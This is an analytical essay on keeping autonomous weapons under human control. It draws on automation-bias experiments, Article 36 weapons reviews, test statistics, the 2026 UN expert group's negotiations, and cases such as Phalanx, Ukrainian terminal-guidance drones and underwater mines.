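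The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes, and the experimenters had reminded them that errors could kill children. A humanlike appearance made little difference, as even a plain machine that gave its verdict in a text box led people to reverse their answers 65% of the time. People who were less sure of their first answer were more likely to change it. Participants were more reluctant to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the other way round, which suggests they took the task seriously.

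Holbrook and colleagues say that their task bears no resemblance to real military procedures. It tested memory, and participants could not look at the mark again or learn whether their earlier answers had been right. A drone operator can often zoom in, wait or ask someone else. The result therefore applies most to a supervisor who has only a fleeting impression to compare with the machine's label, which can nearly be the case in a ten-second check of an unclear image.

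### Do soldiers do better?

The experiments above used students and civilians. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, the cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in 3.9% of the trials with AI advice, and the civilians in 9.0%. These percentages include trials in which the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8% of the time and civilians 18%, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and views and knowledge of AI.

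The cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was. They switched in 8.5% of trials when told that it had been extensively tested and trained, and in 4.6% when told that it was still in testing. The young civilians hardly distinguished between the two. The cadets' response is encouraging, because a supervisor should trust a proven system more than an unproven one.

The comparison does not show that West Point's training caused the difference. Cadets differ from other young people in many ways, and the civilians took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets had not yet served as officers, and they were not under fire during the test.

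Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. This is doubtful because the number of trials roughly matches the total number of easier rounds with an AI adviser, so they may have included rounds in which the participant's first answer was already right. A participant who keeps a right answer after receiving correct advice has not rejected that advice.

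Rates of deference differ widely between the experiments, partly because they were measured differently. Holbrook and colleagues looked only at disagreements, while the wrong-advice trials in the West Point study include some in which the participant had made the same mistake as the machine. Another likely reason is that the cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, while Holbrook's participants had nothing to check against. If so, a supervisor needs evidence independent of the weapon's own classification, such as a clear picture of the object.

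People may also trust machines less when the question is moral. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical military decisions, participants often doubted that a robot could understand right and wrong. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." A supervisor might therefore resist software that classifies a number of civilian deaths as acceptable, yet believe the same software when it misidentifies a bus as a troop carrier. That error would undermine the supervisor's own moral judgement, which would be based on the wrong facts.

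### Human checking in Gaza and Iran

The best-known recent disputes about human checking concern decision-support systems rather than autonomous weapons, but they show how armed forces organise checking when software produces targets quickly.

In Gaza, Israel's army has used the systems Gospel and Lavender to generate recommendations and search databases of suspected fighters. Early reports alleged that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike that Lavender had suggested. Kahn and colleagues consider this probably incorrect, citing later reporting by *The Washington Post*. They think the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders were willing to accept. They discuss this only in a footnote, which doesn't settle what happened. If they are right, how much error to accept was mainly a policy decision, and a stricter confidence threshold would have changed more than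 giving each operator more time.

In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly made extensive use of the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources and helps to identify targets. Kahn and colleagues report that information reached senior commanders in minutes rather than the hours or days it used to take, which helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short time. When an American army corps used Maven earlier, twenty people matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than two thousand in the 2003 Iraq war.

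None of this shows how long anyone spent checking a target. An army that strikes 1,000 targets in a day could give each one five minutes of review with eleven people working eight-hour shifts, so a fast campaign does not have to mean careless checking. But five minutes may be far too little to find out who lives in a building, and some of the two thousand people the software replaced might have noticed that the building's use had changed. To judge the checking, outsiders would need to know the review time per target, how many recommendations reviewers rejected, and what happened to the rest.

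The comparison with autonomous weapons also has limits. An officer reviewing a fixed target may have hours, and no strike happens unless someone decides to carry it out. The supervisor of an autonomous weapon may have seconds to stop a strike that will otherwise go ahead. If officers' checks of fixed targets turn out to have been superficial, there is little reason to expect better checks from supervisors of autonomous weapons.

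### Errors that automation prevents

People also misidentify targets. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its identification. More trust in the system would have saved the passengers. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* describes a more recent mistake, in December 2024, when a US Navy ship in the Red Sea mistook an American fighter for a Houthi missile and shot it down. Both aviators survived.

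A decision aid can cause automation bias and still reduce errors overall. In an invented example, an operator working alone identifies 80% of targets correctly. With an aid, the operator is right 95% of the time when the aid is right, but only 50% of the time when it is wrong. If the aid is right in 90% of cases, the operator's accuracy rises to 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 50 = 90.5%. If the aid is right in only 60%, accuracy falls to 77%. The aid improves accuracy only if it is right more than two-thirds of the time.

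Cummings and Guerlain describe a study of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Pilots with a decision aid did better than those without one when its advice was accurate, but worse when the advice was wrong.

An army that measures the aid's accuracy in peacetime may therefore wrongly conclude that the aid will help in combat, where an enemy's decoys and camouflage can push accuracy below the break-even point. Even when the aid is 90% accurate, more than half of the operator's remaining errors come from the 10% of cases in which it is wrong. These errors may also be concentrated in one type of vehicle, such as tractors misidentified as tanks, and a hundred supervisors may then all approve the same mistake.

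### Training and staffing

After 2003, the Army added incidents like the two shootdowns to its Patriot training. It also taught operators to query the system and look for evidence against its classification. Hawley thinks accepting that the system can be wrong was perhaps the most important change. But he also reports that training did not get much longer, and he has become pessimistic about how much training can do. The general who asked for his help described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and people are bad at staying alert when nothing happens for long periods.

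Reliable automation makes a supervisor's boredom worse. A review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Supervisors of a reliable weapon may therefore need exercises in which instructors make it fail without warning. The Defense Science Board similarly recommended giving Patriot crews confusing scenarios with surprises left out of the briefing.

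The West Point results are consistent with a benefit from training, while the nine-country survey suggests that a brief introduction to AI might do more harm than good, because it could make people confident before they understand AI's limits. Both are indirect evidence. To test the effect of training directly, researchers could randomly assign serving operators to different courses and measure how many of the weapon's errors they catch some months later.

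### What the display should hold back

Cummings and Guerlain responded to their results by changing the interface for the next prototype. The computer would still find every missile that could reach the new target, which is tedious work with up to 128 missiles in the air, but the controller would have to compare them without a recommendation. The icing study had led to a similar view, that an aid should present information without recommending an action unless it is perfectly reliable.

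An autonomous weapon's display could follow the same principle, showing the supervisor the camera image and the features that matched the target profile before any label saying "tank". Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti which found that the best designs prompt people to verify the machine's output independently. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can make misplaced trust more likely. The display matters for experienced operators too, since *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that interfaces contribute to automation bias even in highly trained pilots.

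Holbrook and colleagues suggest borrowing "cognitive forcing functions", which make people think before they accept advice. The system could require a period of deliberation, for example, or give advice only on request. Such functions reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals. But Holbrook and colleagues' own participants had to commit to an answer before the robot spoke, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed. Deciding first is evidently not enough if people cannot check who is right.

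All these measures take time, so they are practical for a munition that can circle while a supervisor assesses the situation, but mostly useless for a weapon that must intercept a missile fifteen seconds away.

### Second checks and workload caps

Keeping the launchers on standby in 2003 was a mandatory second check. It failed because the person who ordered them to "ready" meant "prepare", but the system responded by firing. The check would have worked better if a launch had required a separate command used only for firing. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force imposed a stricter check by taking away the Patriot units' authority to fire on their own, even in self-defence. There were no more Patriot launches in that war. But Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for a unit to obtain permission, so the restriction did no harm only because no more of them came.

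A second reviewer also adds little without independent information. If two reviewers each miss 10% of the weapon's errors, and their misses are unrelated, only 1% of errors will get past both. But if the second reviewer sees the same label on the same screen and tends to agree with the first, the figure stays close to 10%. The second reviewer helps more by using another sensor, or at least by answering before learning what the first one thought.

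A workload cap limits how many weapons one person supervises. Suppose each munition sends its supervisor a request to check a possible target once every five minutes on average, at random times, and each check takes ten seconds. With twelve munitions, the supervisor gets 144 requests an hour and is busy only 40% of the time, but the chance that another request arrives during a given check is 1 − exp(−0.4), or about 33%. With three munitions, it is about 10%.

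In practice, requests would bunch together because several munitions may find the same column of vehicles at once. A cap based on the average workload would then fail when the supervisor was most needed. One solution is to have each munition wait for the supervisor's approval and break off if none comes, instead of attacking unless vetoed. Overloading the supervisor would then make the army miss some targets instead of putting a bus at risk.

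## What can legal review before use establish?

A commander who limits a munition's search to forty minutes, or counts on a supervisor to call it off, has to know in advance, for example, how often it mistakes a bus for a troop carrier and whether an abort command gets through when the enemy is jamming. Commanders can rarely test this themselves. The state should find out before it issues the weapon, and the legal review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires is one occasion to do so.

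The article's single sentence requires a state to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". This applies to weapons the state buys as well as those it builds. The state decides who conducts the review, what evidence they need and whether anyone else may see the result.

### From description to decision

National procedures tend to follow steps like those in a guide the ICRC published in 2006. Suppose an army wants to buy the roadside munition.

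The reviewers start with a description of the weapon and its intended use. They need to know about its sensors, warhead and target profile, how long it can fly, and whether anyone can recall it. They judge the use the army expects, not every possible misuse. A munition meant for use against tank columns in open country therefore raises different questions from the same munition meant for use in towns.

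Next, reviewers check whether any treaty the state has joined bans this kind of weapon outright. A munition that lands beside a path and explodes when a person comes near would be an anti-personnel mine under the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, however sophisticated its software. A state that hasn't joined that treaty could still approve it.

If no specific ban applies, the reviewers turn to the general ones. The weapon must not be of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, which depends mostly on the warhead and hardly at all on autonomy. The weapon must also not be indiscriminate by nature. A weapon is indiscriminate by nature if its users cannot direct it at a specific military objective, or cannot limit its effects as the law requires. Very few weapons fail this test, because one realistic lawful use is enough. Even the weapon that struck 2% of civilian vehicles in the traffic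 example could pass, since some battlefields have no civilian traffic.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether using a new weapon would be prohibited in some or all circumstances. Checking only whether it would be prohibited in all circumstances would establish little about an autonomous weapon. The weapon's software helps distinguish military objects from civilian ones, so reviewers also have to examine test data and work out where, when and against what the army could use the weapon lawfully. They can then approve the weapon, refuse it or approve it with conditions.

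Conditions can turn a review into limits on target, area and time. The findings in this table are invented.

| What the reviewers learn from the tests | Condition of approval |
|---|---|
| The munition strikes 2% of the civilian vehicles it encounters | Use only on ground closed to civilian traffic |
| It confuses one model of tractor with a tank | No use in farming areas until the maker has corrected the software |
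| It drifts 18 metres in its first minute without satellite navigation, and much faster after that | Break off after one minute of jamming |
| Nobody tested it at night | Daylight only |

A condition set in a legal review protects people only if the army includes it in training and in the rules for using the weapon, or the maker builds it into the weapon. For example, the maker could add a timer that operators cannot set above forty minutes.

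### Who has to review, and who does

More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, but counts published over the past decade have generally found about twenty or fewer states with a publicly known procedure for reviewing weapons. Other states may review weapons without publicising it.

Whether a state has joined the Protocol is a poor guide to how it reviews weapons. Ukraine told the expert group that some states outside the Protocol have effective procedures while some parties have none, according to the United Nations transcript for the afternoon of 2 September 2026. Ukraine regards review as an emerging standard of international law, but Türkiye does not accept that such a standard binds states outside the Protocol. Two days later, Türkiye put on record that agreeing to the group's text did not mean recognising its "must" clauses as settled customary law, according to the United Nations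 transcript.

The United States, also outside the Protocol, reviews weapons as a matter of policy. The Department of Defense has required this since 1974, three years before states adopted the Protocol. Lawyers in the service acquiring the weapon conduct the review. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 also required senior officials to approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It exempted some categories from these approvals, including supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks.

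Australia is a party, so it has a legal duty to review weapons. Legal officers in its Department of Defence carry out the reviews, and Australia described the process to the expert group in 2018. In 2019 it presented review as one part of a "system of control" that also includes design, training and the rules for each operation.

Sweden also began its reviews in 1974, but it gives the task to a government-appointed delegation that includes lawyers, medical experts and technical experts. The agencies that develop or buy weapons must notify the delegation of their projects. If it finds a problem, it can press them to change the design, consider an alternative or restrict the weapon's use.

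The American procedure involves more senior people, but they may be the ones who want the weapon. Sweden's mix of expertise looks better suited to autonomous weapons, because lawyers who cannot judge a test report have to rely on the engineers' assessment of it.

### What 3,000 clean trials prove

A modest number of tests can settle most questions about a rifle bullet, because it does much the same damage in a town as in a desert. But an autonomous weapon's performance depends on its surroundings, since snow, dust, a low sun or a new coat of paint can change what the software recognises.

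Suppose testers present the munition with 3,000 civilian vehicles, one at a time, and it attacks none of them. This does not establish a failure rate of zero. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of 3,000 trials without a failure would still be

0.999^3,000 = about 5%.

A weapon with a higher failure rate would pass less often, so the result supports, at 95% confidence, only a failure rate below about 1 in 1,000. More generally, *n* trials without a failure support a rate below about 3/*n*.

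| Trials without a failure | Failure rate supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | below about 1 in 10 |
| 300 | below about 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | below about 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | below about 1 in 10,000 |

To keep wrong strikes to no more than 2% of its strikes on the busiest road in the traffic example, the weapon would have to strike at most one in every 10,000 civilian vehicles. Testers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to support that figure, or about 47,000 trials if the weapon failed once.

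The result holds only for conditions like those in the tests. If just 30 of the 3,000 vehicles were tractors, the trials can only support a claim that the failure rate for tractors is below about 1 in 10. Trials in summer daylight provide no statistical evidence about performance in snow. The trials must also be independent of one another. Three thousand video frames from ten flights over one valley may provide little more evidence than ten trials, because the light and the traffic barely changed during each flight.

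The calculation understates the problem because it treats failures as chance events. An enemy who discovers one disguise that fools the software will use it every time.

It is reasonable to demand 3,000 clean trials from a machine, though armies do not demand them from a pilot, because every munition with the same software has the same blind spot. A single undiscovered error can therefore recur across a whole front, whereas pilots differ enough that one pilot's blind spot is not shared by all the others.

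### How realistic must the tests be?

Few armies could afford to fly a munition past 30,000 vehicles, so testers must simulate many trials. The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS accordingly called for "realistic simulations" of the weapon's use in operational environments. The chair later dropped the word "realistic" because delegations could not agree on what it meant. According to the United Nations transcript for the morning of 2 September, he also said the wording had changed over time so that no battleground would become a testing ground. Brazil warned against any further change that might suggest testing in real operations.

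Ireland did not think purely virtual simulations would be enough. The ICRC proposed that simulations should, as far as feasible, represent the environment in which the weapon is expected to operate. The United Kingdom thought simulations were unnecessary where other tests could establish the weapon's performance. In a joint statement that afternoon, Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security objected to another deletion, of the word "variable" before "environments". According to the United Nations transcript, they feared that a state could then test the weapon in a narrow range of conditions that did not match its actual uses.

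That concern matters more than the choice between computers and test ranges. A simulator contains only what its makers put into it. If none of its tanks has branches or a steel cage on top, testers can learn nothing about tanks that do from a million simulated trials. Testers can check the simulator by repeating some of its scenarios in real flights. If the munition makes mistakes more often in those flights than in the simulator, the simulated failure rate is too low.

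### When does a changed weapon need another review?

Each test result applies only to the version of the software tested. If the maker issues an update every month and testers repeat the 3,000 trials each time, they must run 36,000 trials a year. But an enemy changes its camouflage and jamming while an update is being reviewed, so a long delay could leave soldiers with the version that makes more mistakes.

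Repeating the same 3,000 trials can also mislead reviewers. Engineers who know which images the last version got wrong will fix those errors, and the new version may pass without having improved on anything else. Reviewers therefore need some test cases that the engineers have never seen.

A weapon that uses machine learning can still be usefully reviewed if the maker trains the software beforehand and then freezes it, so that the army fields the version that the testers examined. A weapon that keeps learning in use is much harder to review, because nobody has tested the version that makes the strike. The risk depends on what the weapon learns. Adjusting its flight to gusts of wind hardly affects who gets hurt, but if it changes what it classifies as a tank, it could start hitting different objects.

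The December draft of the GGE on LAWS asked states to ensure that a weapon could not significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". That wording may miss the most worrying case, in which the parameter could remain "tracked armoured vehicles" throughout the mission while the software gradually began to classify tractors as targets. A simpler safeguard is to stop the target-recognition software from learning between reviews.

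States disagreed about which changes should lead to a new review. The December draft set the threshold at a "significant impact" on the weapon's targeting or anticipated effects. Stop Killer Robots wanted to remove "significant", fearing that states would interpret it too permissively. A later version used "substantial" instead. The United Arab Emirates supported that threshold because states would not have to review every minor change. According to the United Nations transcript for 2 September, New Zealand pointed out that a state might need a review to find out whether the impact was substantial.

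The United Kingdom preferred "material", a standard it considered more familiar to weapons reviewers, and the chair adopted that word the next day. According to the United Nations transcript for that morning, he said "substantially" had been unhelpfully ambiguous. The new word does not solve New Zealand's problem, because someone still has to decide what is material before testing it.

The United States suggested a better criterion, which was to review changes that could make a weapon unlawful in all circumstances or could "substantially change the circumstances in which it may lawfully be used". This ties the new review to the conditions that reviewers set in the first one. If an update makes the munition worse at recognising tractors, the army may have to stop using it near farms, so the update needs a review even if programmers changed only a few lines of code. Brazil thought the proposal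 might offer a way forward.

New Zealand's difficulty remains here, but an army could reduce it by routinely running the old and new versions through the same trials, including some the developers had not seen. It would order a full review if the results differed by more than a set amount. The trials could still miss small differences in rare cases, for the reasons given above in the discussion of 30 tractors.

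Russia wanted to delete the clause because it thought the duty of legal review already covered changes to a weapon. Chile also thought Article 36 requires a new review when a modification alters how a weapon functions, but considered the clause non-negotiable for that reason. Both positions make sense for parties to the Protocol, though the clause would at least have told them which changes to watch for, and it would have filled a gap for other states. The United States said on 3 September that it could not accept the clause in the chair's latest version, according to the United Nations transcript for that afternoon.

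The clause is missing from the text the group adopted on 4 September, according to *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean news magazine Hankyoreh 21 (한겨레21). A party that modifies a weapon enough to make it a new one still has to review it under Article 36, but the adopted text does not help it decide when a modification is that large.

### Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable

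Test results are useful to a commander only if they help to anticipate what the weapon will do. Many delegations wanted the group's text to require this by using four terms from an earlier version, which had asked states to ensure that a weapon's effects were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to its users. The December draft left the phrase out. Human Rights Watch asked the chair to reinstate it, arguing that human control could not be meaningful without these qualities. The terms were back in the text by June.

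Russia said on 2 September that it did not understand exactly what the terms meant or how states would apply them in practice, though it was willing to work on definitions. India said it could work with "predictable" and "reliable" but had reservations about "explainable" and "traceable", because they lacked a common interpretation and it could not foresee their consequences for weapon design. Israel also saw no clear standard in those two words and did not see how they related to compliance with IHL. These objections are in the United Nations transcript for that morning.

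The University of Nottingham, which attended as an observer, answered the next day that engineers and regulators in AI and robotics already use the terms. The table paraphrases the university's proposed definitions from the United Nations transcript and adds new examples.

| Term | The university's definition | Example from the roadside |
|---|---|---|
| Traceability | Recording, keeping and reconstructing the weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour | A log contains the image that led the munition to dive at 2.25 |
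| Reliability | The probability that the weapon functions correctly and has the anticipated effects | It spares at least 999 civilian vehicles in 1,000 |
| Predictability | Reliably anticipating its outputs, behaviour and performance in foreseeable conditions | The commander knows that it will also dive at an armoured ambulance |
| Explainability | Understanding its inputs, outputs, behaviour and performance in those conditions | An engineer can establish that it responds to the tracks and not to the gun |

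The definitions show that reliability and predictability can be given workable meanings and are not interchangeable. A munition that attacks every tractor is unreliable but quite predictable, and a commander who knows this can keep it away from farms. A munition that attacks one vehicle in 1,000 for no discernible reason is more reliable but less predictable, because nobody can tell which vehicle it will attack.

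Still, the sceptics had a point, because the definitions contain no thresholds and leave open whether the engineer or the soldier must understand the weapon. Supporters of the terms also disagreed about them. The United Kingdom took "traceable" to mean that someone could reconstruct the system's life cycle, its data and the logic behind its outputs, and thought "explainable" covered this well enough. Pakistan wanted both words because it thought nobody could establish individual accountability or investigate an incident effectively without them. France noted that full explainability may not always be possible or necessary with machine learning.

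China wanted to delete "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" to avoid too much interference in states' domestic affairs. Because this objection was political, no definition of the terms could have resolved it.

Türkiye raised a technical objection after the chair removed "adequate" from the paragraph. It argued that absolute predictability "is not a realistic technical standard for learning systems" and that the text, read literally, would require a guarantee nobody can give for any complex system, whether or not a human operates it. The chair then restored "adequately" before "reliable" but not before "predictable", so Türkiye repeated the argument on 3 September. Pakistan replied that it agreed absolute predictability was unattainable and was not seeking it. It was open to a qualifier but insisted that a system must be predictable if people are to anticipate its behaviour and effects.

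The two delegations' points are compatible. No finite number of trials without a failure can show that a weapon's failure rate is zero, which supports Türkiye's point. But a commander has much better grounds for an assessment after 30,000 relevant trials without a failure than after 30, which supports Pakistan's. A word such as "adequately" would have accommodated both, though each state would then have decided for itself how many trials were adequate.

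By then the draft no longer contained "explainable", and the United States and Israel wanted to delete the whole subparagraph. 한겨레21 reports that none of the four terms appears in the adopted text. As the chair described it to a preparatory meeting for the review conference, the text still requires that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances "can be understood". The United Nations transcript of that meeting does not record how much understanding is enough.

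Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute had suggested dropping the terms "predictability", "reliability" and "traceability" but keeping their substance. They noted that predictability was already implicit in the draft's ban on weapons whose effects nobody could anticipate, and reliability in the clauses on testing and bias. A sentence on operational logs could provide traceability. The plan was sensible, but it depended on the other clauses surviving, and according to 한겨레21, the ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects was also deleted.

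### Can a state be trusted to review its own weapons?

States rarely publish their reviews, so outsiders usually cannot tell what a reviewer examined, or whether a review took place at all. States have good reason to keep test failures secret, since an enemy could use a list of the disguises that fool a munition. Secrecy about the review method is harder to justify. The United Kingdom has published a description of how it reviews weapons without publishing the reviews themselves, and other states could do the same.

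The chair's draft encouraged states to exchange their review practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrets. According to the United Nations transcript for 2 September, the United Kingdom considered this the most valuable part of the paragraph because it could build international confidence in the standards that reviewers apply. The exchange would probably help a state that wants to review weapons properly but does not know how, though it would do little about a state that does not want to.

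Reviews also depend on the judgement of the state that wants the weapon. Much of IHL works this way, since commanders assess their own attacks. An internal lawyer who joins a project early may get a design changed without anyone outside hearing of it, so the scarcity of publicly known refusals is weak evidence that reviewers approve everything. But a reviewer whose ministry has already spent years and large sums on a munition is under pressure to find a condition on its use that would allow approval.

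Russia trusted legal reviews more than the evidence justifies. Under a clause in the draft at the time, states were not to manufacture or acquire autonomous weapons that they could not use lawfully. According to the United Nations transcript for the morning of 2 September, Russia thought this clause contradicted the one on legal review, because a review would already have stopped such weapons. Austria replied that the clause followed from Article 36, since a state should not acquire a weapon that has failed its review. Austria's reading is more convincing because, with perhaps twenty known review procedures in the world, no one can assume that a review has taken place.

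A state that buys weapons abroad has to conduct its own review, but the maker holds the test results and training data. A youth organisation concerned with IHL urged the expert group to consider how states could ensure transparency and oversight among the companies and data suppliers involved. Türkiye stated for the record that nothing in the final report should be read as requiring anyone to share source code or training data. Before signing a contract, a buyer has some leverage to insist on seeing test results or running its own trials, but a small army buying a popular munition may not have enough to secure either.

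Without a common standard, two states can review the same munition and reach different results. This is sometimes justified, because the states have joined different treaties or intend to use the munition in different places. It is harder to justify if one state relied on 30 trials and the other on 30,000. States could address this, even without agreeing on an acceptable failure rate, by agreeing on what a test report must contain, such as the software version, the number of independent trials, the conditions and every failure. A reviewer in the buying state could then at least see whether anyone had tested the munition near tractors.

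## Why does no single set of measures fit every weapon, place and user?

Requiring a person to approve each strike is practical for the roadside munition but not for a warship under missile attack. Other measures also work better for some weapons and places than for others. The table compares four cases and leaves out legal review, which all four need.

| Weapon | Measures that do most of the work | Measures that add little or cannot work |
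|---|---|---|
| A ship's close-in gun, such as Phalanx | A narrow target profile; the choice of when to allow automatic fire and in which directions; keeping friendly aircraft clear | Checking each target, because there is no time; a short time limit, because the ship needs protection for as long as the threat lasts |
| A drone that completes its attack after jamming cuts the link | The pilot's choice of target; a short final leg; breaking off if the software loses the target | An abort command, because the drone cannot receive it |
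| An underwater weapon out of contact for weeks | A narrow target profile; the choice of waters; a timer | Supervision and recall; a limit of minutes or hours |
| A weapon seeking people in a city | None, unless a person approves each strike, and then the weapon is no longer autonomous | A target profile, because appearance does not settle a person's status; limits on area and time, because civilians are everywhere |

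### A gun with seconds to act

Phalanx, a ship's last line of defence, reaches only a couple of kilometres, and a missile flying at 700 metres per second covers two kilometres in under three seconds. The gun's radar and computer check whether a contact is closing on the ship, whether its speed is within set limits, and whether it could still turn and hit the ship. Phalanx cannot tell friend from foe on its own.

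Such a crude profile works at sea because little except a missile flies fast and straight at a warship. The main risk is to friendly forces. In 1991 a Phalanx on the American frigate *Jarrett*, in automatic mode, fired at a cloud of metal decoy strips that the battleship *Missouri* had released against an incoming missile, and some rounds hit the *Missouri*. In 1996 a Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer *Yūgiri* shot down the American aircraft that was towing its practice target. Both aviators ejected safely. A crew can reduce these risks by blocking fire towards other ships and holding the gun back until aircraft are clear, and it can make both decisions before the last three seconds.

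The same gun needs different measures on land than at sea. On a ship it fires solid metal rounds, which drop into the sea if they miss, so it hardly matters whether they can self-destruct. The US Army mounted the gun on trailers to shoot down rockets and mortar shells aimed at its bases in Iraq, including in Baghdad. Solid rounds that missed over a city would fall on people, so the land version fires explosive rounds that destroy themselves in the air, which is one of the main protections for civilians there.

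### A drone that loses its pilot

In Ukraine, pilots steer small attack drones by watching video from the drone's camera. The radio link often fails just before impact, because the jammer is near the target and the drone is flying low. Terminal guidance software then takes over, keeping the chosen object in the camera's view and steering towards it. According to *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026), a report in a Norwegian engineering magazine, pilots still flew the drones by hand in June 2026, while neural networks recognised objects and steered the last leg. One such drone is the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law.

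If the software takes control 500 metres from the target and the drone flies at 25 metres per second, nobody can call off the attack in the last twenty seconds. A bus could pull up beside the target in that time. But the drone's pilot saw the actual vehicle moments before, so the attack resembles one with an ordinary guided missile. The roadside munition, by contrast, searched for forty minutes, and its commander had never seen the object it struck.

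If smoke or a tree hides the vehicle, the drone may break off, fly on to where the vehicle last was, or look for something similar. In the last case, the pilot has in effect chosen a category of target rather than one object. A drone that can do this counts as autonomous on the chair's reading, even if its pilots seldom use the function. A sensible restriction would allow a drone without a link to strike only the object its pilot chose. Testers would also have to check how often the software switches from one vehicle to another when two pass close together.

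An army can also protect the link by using drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries no radio signal to jam. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that these made up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard was using by September 2026, up from about a fifth. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag, and the figures cover only one force, but they weaken the claim that jamming leaves armies no choice except autonomy.

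Russia and Ukraine are both moving beyond terminal guidance, though reports differ on how far they have got. In September, *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026), from the Ukrainian news agency UNN, described AI that navigates, recognises targets and corrects a drone's course under jamming but cannot yet fully replace the operator. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December with drones that use autonomous guidance, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. The drones over Kyiv may not have chosen their own targets, since autonomous guidance can also mean flying a preset route without satellite navigation. Kryzhanivska adds that analysts think Russia has been using daytime raids to train and calibrate autonomous systems for later attacks.

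Kakissis (2026), in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, reports President Zelenskyy's warning that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027. If drones begin to search for targets on their own, they will lose the main measure of control used today, which is the pilot's choice of target. Their users would then need limits on targets, area and time that are largely unnecessary for a piloted drone.

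### Weeks without contact

During the Cold War the United States built a mine called CAPTOR, a torpedo in a capsule anchored to the deep seabed. It listened for submarines, let surface ships pass and released the torpedo when it detected a target. Radio waves hardly penetrate seawater, so nobody could usefully supervise it.

For an anti-submarine weapon, the target profile can rule out most civilian objects, because few of them sound like a military submarine. It is less useful for distinguishing an enemy's submarine from one belonging to a neutral state or an ally. A navy can reduce this risk by choosing waters where no friendly submarine should be and warning allies to stay out, although a wider warning would also reveal the weapon's location to the enemy.

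An underwater weapon should respond to losing contact in almost the opposite way to a drone. China told the expert group that some small autonomous weapons deactivate automatically once disconnected. This suits a drone over a village, but an underwater weapon designed this way would switch off as soon as it submerged. The United States objected to requiring that people be able to deactivate a weapon "in a timely manner", because IHL sets no abstract time limits. It proposed neutralising the weapon, as far as feasible, when it no longer serves its military purpose. Both statements are in the United Nations transcript for the afternoon of 1 September 2026. The American wording works for a weapon that someone can reach. But users cannot signal to a weapon on the seabed that the war has ended, so in practice they have to guess in advance how long its military purpose will last and set a timer.

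### People in a city

Suppose a weapon searches for enemy fighters in a city where 100 civilians per square kilometre are outdoors and visible to its camera, which is a low figure. A search box 200 metres square covers 0.04 square kilometres and contains four civilians on average. If civilians are spread at random, the chance that the box contains none is exp(−4), or about 2%. For a 90% chance of an empty box, the commander would have to shrink it to about 32 metres square, roughly the front of one building. A commander who can confine the weapon to an area that small can usually look at the area before using it.

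A weapon that uses facial recognition to find one named fighter has a narrower target profile, but most of its matches may still be false because nearly everyone it scans is someone else. If it scans 100,000 faces and wrongly matches one in 10,000, it produces ten false matches and at most one correct one. Even a correct match shows only who the person is, not whether he is wounded, surrendering or surrounded by civilians.

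Better software would reduce the false matches but would not answer the objection from human dignity. *Filling the Empty Box*, an essay for the European Society of International Law, argues that people attacked by a machine cannot appeal to shared humanity, and it extends this objection to decisions about property. The objection would then seem to rule out even an autonomous weapon that destroys an empty lorry, and few governments would go that far.

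A person could instead examine each match and approve or reject the strike. That would remove many of the errors, but the experiments on automation bias suggest that a quick look at a label on a screen may not remove enough of them.

### How far can one measure replace another?

The roadside munition searches eight square kilometres for forty minutes. Suppose its supervisor would stop three out of every four wrong strikes, and civilian vehicles enter the area at a steady rate. If jamming prevents supervision, the expected number of wrong strikes on those vehicles quadruples. The commander can make up for the lost supervision by cutting the search to ten minutes or the area to two square kilometres, either of which brings the expected number back to its old level.

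The better a supervisor is at stopping wrong strikes, the more search time the commander must give up to replace them. To replace a supervisor who would stop 99 of every 100 wrong strikes, the commander would have to cut the search to 24 seconds, and the munition would find almost nothing.

A shorter search does not prevent the weapon from mistaking the burned-out wreck for a working vehicle. Someone has to notice the wreck beforehand and exclude it from the search area, or the software has to tell the two apart. Limits set in advance also cannot account for later news, such as a ceasefire, that a supervisor could act on.

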